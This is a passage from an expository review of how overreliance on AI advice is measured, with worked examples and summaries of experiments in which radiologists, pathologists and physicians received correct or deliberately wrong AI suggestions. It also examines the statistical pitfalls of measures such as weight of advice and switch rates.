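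### Reading the same cases twice

Another way to get an unaided judgement is to have experts read the cases alone, then read the same cases with the tool after a washout period in which their memory of the cases can fade. The experts don't have to commit to an answer just before seeing the advice, and researchers compare each expert with their own earlier performance, so differences in skill matter less. Rosbach and colleagues used a two-week washout period with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images.

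Everyone in that experiment did the unaided reading first, so any improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the AI. Randomising the order would balance the effects of practice between aided and unaided readings, but experts who started with the tool might remember its advice during their unaided reading. A longer washout period between readings makes this less likely but leaves more time for other things to change.

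Experts who read a case twice sometimes change their verdict even without advice. Suppose reviewer B rereads the 100 changes without the tool and reverses 7 of the 70 right verdicts and 7 of the 30 wrong ones. B has switched 14 verdicts, but accuracy stays at 70%. If these reversals are spread evenly, 1.4 of them fall among the 14 changes where a harmful switch was possible and 5.6 among the 24 where a helpful one was possible. In an experiment with a washout period, most of B's 2 harmful switches and nearly half of the 12 helpful ones could therefore have happened without the tool's advice.

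To estimate how many switches would happen without the tool, experimenters can have experts do some of the second readings unaided, on randomly chosen cases, and subtract the switch rate in those readings from the rate in the aided ones. Rosbach and colleagues had no unaided second readings. They counted 38 harmful and 29 helpful switches in 560 aided judgements, and an unknown share of both would have happened anyway. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold, so a change from 24% to 26% could count as a switch. Their harmful switch rate of 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, so the rate among judgements where a harmful switch was possible must be higher.

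### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the most common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In the earlier testing example, moving from 60 hours to 44 after advice of 40 gives a weight of −16 ÷ −20, or 0.8. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that the measure needs estimates on a continuous scale. It therefore works for hours of testing but not for a choice between approving and rejecting a change.

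The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. For example, if the tool suggests 58 hours and the reviewer moves from 60 to 50, the weight is 5. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

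They used a variant that divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. A reviewer who raises an estimate from 60 hours to 80 after advice of 40 scores 0.33, the same as one who lowers it from 60 to about 53.

Average weights can mislead even when every value is valid. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three sets of advice-taking studies and found three peaks in the distributions of the weights people gave to advice, along with clear differences between people who chose one estimate and people who averaged the two. If half the participants ignore the advice, a fifth go halfway and the rest adopt it, the average weight is 0.4, although nobody gave the advice that weight. Earlier research described by Schultze (2015)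 also suggests that people give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate, so one tool could seem less influential than another just because its estimates are more often far from people's own.

Random variation between an expert's two readings can also look like the tool's influence. Suppose an expert estimates 60% tumour cells on the first reading and 45% on the second, without looking at the tool's estimate of 40%. The weight of advice is 0.75, even though the advice had no effect. Averaging over many readings may not remove this error, because experts whose first estimate is unusually high tend to give a lower one the second time, and a good tool's estimate will usually be lower too.

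The formula does not include the correct answer, so researchers can identify anchoring only by comparing the observed weight with the weight the advice deserved.

### Measures for verdicts

For verdicts, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the tool's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. Reviewer A's switch fraction is 100% and reviewer B's is 37% (14 of 38 initial disagreements). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that measures like the switch fraction and the weight of advice describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to measure whether they rely on it appropriately.

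Guo and colleagues criticise the practice of counting every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. This count also includes cases in which the person was already wrong and the advice changed nothing. In the example with 100 changes, a reviewer who never looked at the tool would make the same mistake on 6 of the 20 changes it gets wrong, and so would appear to over-rely on it 30% of the time. Raees and Papangelis separate these cases out by listing all eight combinations of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision.

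Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the first verdict and the advice agree. They then calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first verdict and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer. This is the helpful switch rate.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first verdict and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is 100% minus the harmful switch rate.

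Reviewer A scores 100% and 0%, and reviewer B scores 50% and 86%. Either rate can mislead on its own. In the hotel review experiment, participants who were given no explanations switched in 28% of the cases where that was harmful and in 30% of the cases where it was helpful. They seem mostly to have kept their first answers whether the advice was good or bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took their relative self-reliance of 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

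The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance but reduced relative self-reliance, meaning that people followed both correct and incorrect advice more often.

Leaving out cases of agreement also means that neither rate captures false reassurance. If a reviewer wrongly thinks a change is sound and the tool agrees, the reviewer may drop a doubt that would otherwise have led to another look. Researchers could look for this effect by recording confidence before and after the advice, or by checking how often reviewers correct themselves when they get a second look without advice.

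### Sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, one of which may do much more harm than the other. Sensitivity is the share of defective changes that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound changes that the reviewer lets through. Suppose a tool makes reviewers more willing to object, raising sensitivity from 60% to 75% but lowering specificity from 90% to 80%. If half the changes in the test are defective, accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5%. If only 7% are defective, accuracy falls from about 88% to 80%.

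In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, only 91 of 1,320 possible findings (about 7%) were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

Splitting sensitivity and specificity by whether the tool flagged the change helps identify the type of error. Reviewers who become less sensitive to defects that the tool missed are probably making omission errors, and those who become less specific where it raised a false alarm are probably making commission errors. Both results need to be compared with unaided judgements of the same changes, since the defects that a tool misses may be harder for everyone to find.

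### Regression across people and cases

Rosbach and colleagues' 560 aided judgements came from 28 people and 20 images, so they were not independent. One cautious pathologist or one confusing image could affect many of them. Mixed-effects regression accounts for this by estimating the effect of the advice while allowing each person, and ideally each case, a different baseline. Rosbach and colleagues' model included a term for each participant but none for each image, so it is less certain that their results would hold for other images.

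Regression can also help show whether a feature, such as an explanation, makes people better at judging advice or only more likely to follow it. The regression includes whether participants got the feature, whether the advice was right, and the interaction between the two. The interaction shows whether the feature changes people's response to right advice more than to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the result is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

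Regression does not remove retest noise. Rosbach and colleagues predicted each aided estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The coefficients were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, which they interpreted as moderate anchoring. But a single unaided estimate is an imperfect record of what the expert thinks, and a good AI estimate contains information about the same image. The AI's estimate could therefore help predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert never saw the AI's. This probably accounts for some of the 0.44, but it is hard to say how much without a second unaided estimate.

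### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

Guo and colleagues compare people's performance with two scores. The baseline is the score from always following the tool or never following it, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the best score a rational decision-maker could expect by choosing between the person's verdict and the tool's in each case.

In the example with 100 changes, the baseline is 80. If reviewers could always tell from the code whether they or the tool was right, the benchmark would be 94, because they would lose only the 6 changes that both they and the tool got wrong. A rational decision-maker would then follow the tool in 24 of the 38 disagreements. Reviewers A and B both score 80, but A should follow the tool less often and B more often. A follows it in all 38 disagreements and loses 14 points by relying on it too much. B follows it in only 14. Following it in 14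 cases where it was right would have given a score of 84, so B loses 10 points by relying on the tool too little and another 4 by sometimes following it when it was wrong.

These losses depend on how well a reader could tell from the code who was right. If the code held no clues, always following the tool would be the best policy, and A would have lost nothing. B chose mostly helpful switches, which shows that the code holds some clues, but perhaps not enough for even a perfect reader to settle every disagreement.

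The benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different, as in code review. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating every observed outcome as if it had been knowable in advance, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. When they applied the upper bound to an experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI too often but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

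Schemmer and colleagues use a simpler test: reliance is appropriate only if the person with the tool does better than both the person alone and the tool alone. Neither reviewer passes on the original codebase, because both only match the tool's 80. On the codebase with the weaker tool, B passes with 75, compared with 70 for the unaided reviewer and 60 for the tool.

### Open-ended search

Most of these measures assume that the expert and the tool answer the same question, but a code reviewer also has to decide which questions to ask. Before reading the tool's comment about an endless loop, a reviewer may have had no opinion about retries, so there is no first verdict to compare with the final one. Researchers could ask for a complete unaided review first, but the reviewer would then have searched the code before seeing the tool's comments. The comments could do little to direct that search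 or cut it short, and this influence on the search causes many omission errors.

Planting defects in the code and comparing separate groups of aided and unaided reviewers works better here. Suppose there are 20 planted defects and the tool flags 12 of them. Unaided reviewers find 6 of those 12 and 4 of the other 8. Aided reviewers find 11 of the 12 and 2 of the other 8. The tool helps overall, because aided reviewers find 13 defects instead of 10, but it also halves the number of unflagged defects they find.

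An even better experiment would vary which defects the tool flags. For each defect, some reviewers would have no tool, some would see a comment about that defect, and others would see comments only about other defects. If reviewers who saw comments only about other defects found the defect less often than reviewers with no tool, the comments probably drew their attention away or led them to stop early. Researchers would also need to record how long reviewers spent reading, since time spent on the tool's comments leaves less for the rest of the code.

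Scoring is also harder. Specificity is the share of defect-free places that a reviewer correctly leaves alone, and there is no natural way to count those places in a program. Researchers can instead count false comments per review, but real code may contain defects that nobody planted, so someone has to check whether each unexpected comment is wrong.

A review comment may also contain an argument, which a reviewer can check or take on trust. Researchers could test which reviewers do by giving one group a sound argument and another an equally fluent but false one. If both groups accept the argument they see about equally often, they are probably not checking it.

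## Experiments that give experts wrong advice

Much of the evidence on how experts respond to wrong AI advice comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a later scan can show which diagnosis was correct. Researchers usually create the errors themselves or choose cases that a real tool gets wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that seemed to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography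 Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the top row combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the study had no unaided readings to separate the two. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right on their own, correct suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have got 70% right, correct suggestions added only 10 points and wrong ones took away 50.

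The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms. The study's abstract mentions no radiologists who saw the correct category for the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, so those 12 may have been harder. After right suggestions, radiologists with five months' experience did almost as well as those with nearly 11 years, so either the mammograms with right suggestions were easy or the suggestions helped the beginners a great deal. If they helped that much, a good part of the 60-point gap comes from the beginners losing that help.

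The run of ten correct suggestions was meant to make the system credible. If the radiologists could tell that all ten were correct, and had no earlier opinion of the system, they could reasonably have expected it to be correct about 92% of the time (11 ÷ 12, by Laplace's rule of succession). After those ten suggestions, it was correct only 70% of the time, so some of the radiologists' trust may have been a sensible response to a misleading record.

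It is also unclear how much it mattered that the advice seemed to come from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. What researchers call automation bias may partly be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

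### Mistakes that experts would have made anyway

An expert who gives the same wrong answer as a tool may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant suggested possible diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctor could see them in only some.

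When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestions gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see them, after statistical adjustment. The assistant used the same conversation as the doctor, so misleading symptoms could have fooled both. Looking only at the aided consultations would therefore overstate the effect of the bad advice. The best estimate of that effect is 17 percentage points, but it is uncertain because the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also increased how often doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

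Experts given wrong advice can be less accurate than they would be with no advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, predictions from a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### Physicians with AI training

Teaching experts about a tool's weaknesses is an obvious way to reduce overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half received unaltered recommendations,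 and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

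These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the cases with errors. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among those who did.

But the comparison group had correct advice on those same cases, so the gap combines any harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. That help may have been large. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites another trial of AI-trained physicians, by Qazi and colleagues, in which those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. The cases in that trial may have been harder, so the comparison is loose.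 Still, if correct advice helped nearly as much in the 2025 trial, its loss could explain the whole gap, and physicians who received the planted errors may have done no worse than they would have alone. A third group with no recommendations would have shown whether they did.

The missing group also limits what the trial shows about training. Physicians who recognised and ignored every planted error could still have scored lower than colleagues who received the right answer. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect of wrong advice, only that a sizeable gap remained afterwards.

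*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives more direct evidence that training left room for improvement in how physicians used AI recommendations. In its trial, 72 AI-trained physicians all had access to recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw a cue rating each recommendation's reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The rating was based on three LLMs and gave them new information, so the gain doesn't show that the others had been careless.

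### Missed cancers and false alarms

When an AI tool marks suspicious areas, experts may be much better at correcting its false alarms than its misses. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with 10 readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers used the tool's real output but selected cases to include many of its mistakes. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

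On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the tool. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared about three cases alone and five or six with the tool.

Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, Taib and colleagues compared readings of the same cases with and without advice, so differences in difficulty can't explain these changes. The rise in specificity is surprising, however, since a false alarm ought to make a reader more suspicious. Readers may have found the scores reassuring. The tool showed a mark whenever its score reached 10 out of 100, and unaided readers had already wrongly called most of these cases suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on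 mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area without the tool. With the tool, only two did, even though it had placed three marks on the images. Two of those marks scored 35 and the other scored 10, and a reader could easily take such low scores as a sign that little was wrong.

Another possibility is that readers became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second session. That alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The experiment can't rule this out because all readers read the cases unaided first and none repeated the unaided reading.

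The eye-tracking data are some evidence against a general change between sessions. Readers looked at fewer points per second on the cancers that the tool had missed (0.44, down from 0.47), and for slightly less time at each point on the false alarms (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images, but a general change should have affected those cases too. Still, the changes in gaze were only about 6% and 4%, and seem too small to explain why readers found so many fewer cancers. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

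RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study by Jesse Gommers and colleagues in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. This shift in attention helps when the tool marks the right places, but becomes a problem when the cancer is somewhere else.

With any tool that flags problems, a flag is much easier to check than the absence of one. A radiologist can recheck a marked area in seconds, but has to search the whole image to check that the tool missed nothing. In the earlier payment example, a reviewer can check the comment about endless retries by following one loop. To find the double charge that the tool missed, they would have to trace what happens after every kind of failure. If programmers behave like these radiologists, reviewers will correct a tool's false comments more reliably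 than they find the defects it missed.

Lowering the score at which a tool marks a finding reduces missed cancers but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Taib and colleagues recommend reducing missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms, but without increasing the number of marks. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Toolmakers can't meet both aims by changing the threshold alone, because a lower threshold adds marks. Makers of code review tools face a similar choice when they decide whether to suppress minor or uncertain comments to save reviewers' attention.

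### How much experience protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones after a wrong suggestion. This doesn't necessarily mean that they were more sceptical, because they would probably have done better without any suggestions too. Radiologists can't defend a different opinion against the tool unless they know enough to form one. But the researchers also measured how biased the ratings were, and when the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group scored 4.0, the moderately experienced group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2.

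The beginners also gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Following the system is sensible for someone who believes that. Accurate information about how often they and the system are right would probably help these radiologists more than a general reminder to think critically.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a smaller difference between experience levels in a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the advice appeared first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of their 60 decisions on altered cases (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). With two people in each group, the difference could easily reflect individual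 habits.

Experts also have less to gain from advice. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnose five cases of rare blood disease. The physicians answered first on their own, again after seeing an LLM's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The less experienced physicians and those from other specialties improved significantly, but the blood specialists, who had done better to begin with, did not.

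Suppose a tool is right in 70% of cases, its errors are independent of the physician's, and physicians who are wrong switch to the tool's correct answer half the time. A specialist who is right 90% of the time alone gains only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy from those switches, but could lose up to 27 by switching from correct answers to the tool's wrong ones. The specialist ends up less accurate if they make more than about 13% of those harmful switches. A novice who is right 40% of the time alone gains 21 points and could lose at most 12, so they would benefit even if they accepted every piece of wrong advice. A specialist therefore needs to be much better than a novice at rejecting wrong advice to avoid losing accuracy.

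Yu and colleagues also report that the odds of a physician's answer staying the same or getting worse were about 46 times higher when the LLM's list left out the correct diagnosis (confidence interval about 6 to almost 5,900). Seeing the LLM's reasoning did not remove the effect. The researchers conclude that lists that omit the correct diagnosis can mislead physicians. But their measure groups answers that got worse with answers that did not change, and such a list would usually leave the answer unchanged even if the physician ignored it. The result is good evidence that wrong output removes the benefit of an LLM, but much weaker evidence that it makes physicians worse than they were alone.

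### Planted errors and errors in real use

An LLM's own mistakes may be less harmful than mistakes planted by researchers, at least when experts answer first. Bentegeac and colleagues gave difficult kidney cases to 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists. One group worked without AI. The other gave an initial answer, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answer. The final lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of evaluations with AI and 37.2% without. Physicians corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers that were followed by a right suggestion, and only one of the 69 right answers that were followed by a wrong suggestion became wrong.

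That last figure probably makes the physicians look more resistant to wrong advice than they were. The two groups completed 556 evaluations between them, and about a quarter of first answers in the AI group were right, so the 69 answers seem to be roughly all the right first answers in that group, including those where GPT-5 agreed. If GPT-5 was wrong in only seven of those cases, for example, the harmful switch rate was one in seven. The physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, doing so made radiologists less likely to agree with their tool.

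Experiments in which a tool is often wrong show that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm the tool does at its real error rate. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the tool missed 35% of cancers, and the medians suggest that readers found 32 fewer of every 100 cancers that the tool missed than they would have without it. Suppose they also found 5 more of every 100 that it marked, a figure invented for illustration. Over every 100 cancers, they would lose about 11 and gain about 3, so the tool would do harm overall. If it missed only 10% and readers were just as susceptible, they would lose about 3 and gain between 4 and 5, so they would find more cancers with the tool than without it.

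Experts might also be more or less susceptible to wrong advice outside the laboratory. They may check a tool less when it is rarely wrong, but a radiologist with a real patient may take more care than one in an experiment. Cancer is also far rarer in practice. Two-thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' test had cancer, whereas radiologists working without AI in a Swedish screening programme found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

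That Swedish figure comes from the MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, with the same specificity and 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. If the AI made radiologists overlook some cancers, its benefits outweighed that harm in this programme. The trial can't show how many cancers they overlooked because of the AI, since it compared groups of women and did not test what each radiologist would have found alone.

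## Experiments that change when and how advice is shown

To try to keep wrong advice from misleading experts, a tool's designers can show the advice later, explain it or withhold some of it, and employers can allow more time for each decision or pay for accuracy. If a measure makes people ignore the tool more often, they will abandon fewer right answers because of wrong advice, but they will also correct fewer of their own mistakes. A good test of these measures therefore includes both right and wrong advice, but several experiments have used only one kind.

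### Answering before seeing the advice

A tool can't sway an expert's first opinion if the expert has to record it before the advice appears. In code review, researchers have proposed showing reviewers the tool's comments last, and Meta has hidden suggested patches from reviewers. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues described earlier, 11 of the 19 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's output together with each X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, and all checked the same 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged any finding that scored at least 60%.

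Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Some of this difference came from the flag itself. A finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, but only the first is flagged. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. For those who answered first, the rates were 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. They rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of their gap probably reflects what was in the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the two gaps is a reasonable estimate of the flag's effect.

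The flags had less influence on findings that would need immediate treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the advice at once and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

Agreeing with a tool less often doesn't necessarily mean judging better, so the table shows the radiologists' accuracy. It covers the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, because the right answer is most certain for those.

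| | Advice shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. They relied on it less, but showed no sign of being better at choosing when to rely on it. At these rates, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of the findings. It was wrong on 6% of all the findings in the experiment, and overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the advice immediately and 90% when they answered first. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

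The radiologists who answered first also rejected a lot of good advice. They made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed only 70, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The published rates of accuracy and agreement imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of these conflicts, if the majority opinion of at least ten other radiologists is taken as correct. Switching would therefore have helped in about 800 cases, but the radiologists switched in at most 65 of them. They avoided harmful switches mainly by hardly switching at all, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students stayed too close to their partial calculations.

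The order also affected which findings radiologists wanted a second opinion on. They could mark any finding they would have discussed with a colleague in real work, and both groups marked about 1% of findings. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, those who saw the advice at once wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For urgent findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, those who saw the advice at once wanted a second opinion less often (1%, compared with 3%).

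Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists who saw the advice from the start considered it more seriously. That is plausible for cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. When they agree, though, skipping the second opinion is harder to justify if the radiologist saw the advice first, because the advice may have caused the agreement.

Answering first did not take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Radiologists who answered first found the AI helpful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance.

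As a compromise, Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the advice immediately but asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or consult a colleague, when they reject confident advice about an urgent finding. This could recover some helpful switches to the AI's advice. It would not help when radiologists accept wrong advice, because only disagreement would trigger the extra step.

### Pathologists under time pressure

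Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may run a test on an unsuitable sample and get a false negative. Rosbach and colleagues gave this task to 28 experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

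The AI was a working model whose mistakes were its own. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The experts' average errors, in percentage points, were:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The estimates improved on average, but the experts made more harmful switches (38) than helpful ones (29). Both results are possible because Rosbach and colleagues counted a switch only when an estimate crossed the 25% threshold that one type of genetic test requires. For example, if the true value is 50%, an estimate that moves from 70% to 55% becomes much more accurate but doesn't count as a helpful switch, because it was above 25% both times.

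Some of the 38 harmful switches (7% of aided readings) would probably have happened without the AI. Suppose an expert's estimates for one image average 20% and vary with a standard deviation of 7 points. About 24% of those estimates will be above the threshold, so the chance that the expert's first estimate is below it and the second is above it is about 18%. If three of the 20 images were like this and the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for all three, the 28 experts would make about 15 harmful switches without any influence from the AI. The rate due to the AI would then be about 4%. But if the AI's mistakes were all on images far from the threshold, nearly all of the 7% could be due to the AI.

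The existing data could narrow this range. Rosbach and colleagues counted only switches to the AI's side of the threshold. Experts who switched away from the AI's side can't have been following it, so the frequency of those switches would give a rough estimate of how often experts change their minds anyway. This would probably be an underestimate, since seeing that the AI agrees may stop people from changing their minds.

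The same problem affects the evidence that these experts could tell good advice from bad. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference makes the experts look more discerning than they were, because if an expert's first estimate was unusually bad, the AI's was probably closer to the truth, and the expert's second estimate would probably have been closer too, even without advice.

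Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as stronger anchoring. Giving the AI more weight may also have been sensible, because the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse. If an expert and the AI were equally accurate without the countdown, and their errors were independent, the best weight on the AI would be 0.5. An increase in the expert's average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points would raise that to about 0.56, close to the observed increase of 0.07. A less reliable first estimate also predicts the second one less well, which could shift the regression weights even if the experts used the AI in the same way.

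The experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. After these switches, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but errors varied so widely among these few cases that a difference of 8 points could easily be chance. They don't report how many helpful switches the experts made under time pressure. The AI reduced the average error by about 3 points with the countdown and 2 points without it, so there is no sign that relying more on the AI did overall harm.

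### More time to reconsider

Rastogi and colleagues tested the same question more directly, with lay people. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, based on ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The workers first practised on 15 students, then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each decision and could not move on early.

The workers rejected 48% of the eight predictions that the researchers had reversed when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the other 28 predictions, 21 of which were right, about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped them reject wrong advice without making them reject much more of the good advice. But they always saw the AI's prediction before answering, so the experiment can't show how many of them changed their minds after seeing it. Extra time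 is also less likely to help people who, unlike these workers, don't know enough to spot the mistakes.

A second experiment, with 479 lay people, tested giving extra time only where it would be useful. One group had 25 seconds per student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another had the same times and was also told which it was. Two comparison groups had the same average time, fixed for one and distributed at random for the other. A fifth group had 25 seconds per student and worked without AI.

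When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people with a fixed time were right 36.4% of the time, and people with extra time alone were right 37.5% of the time. People who had extra time and could also see that the AI's confidence was low were right 43.8% of the time. Seeing the confidence may have helped more than the extra time did, but no group saw it without extra time. All three groups did much worse on these students than people without AI, who were right 61.8% of the time.

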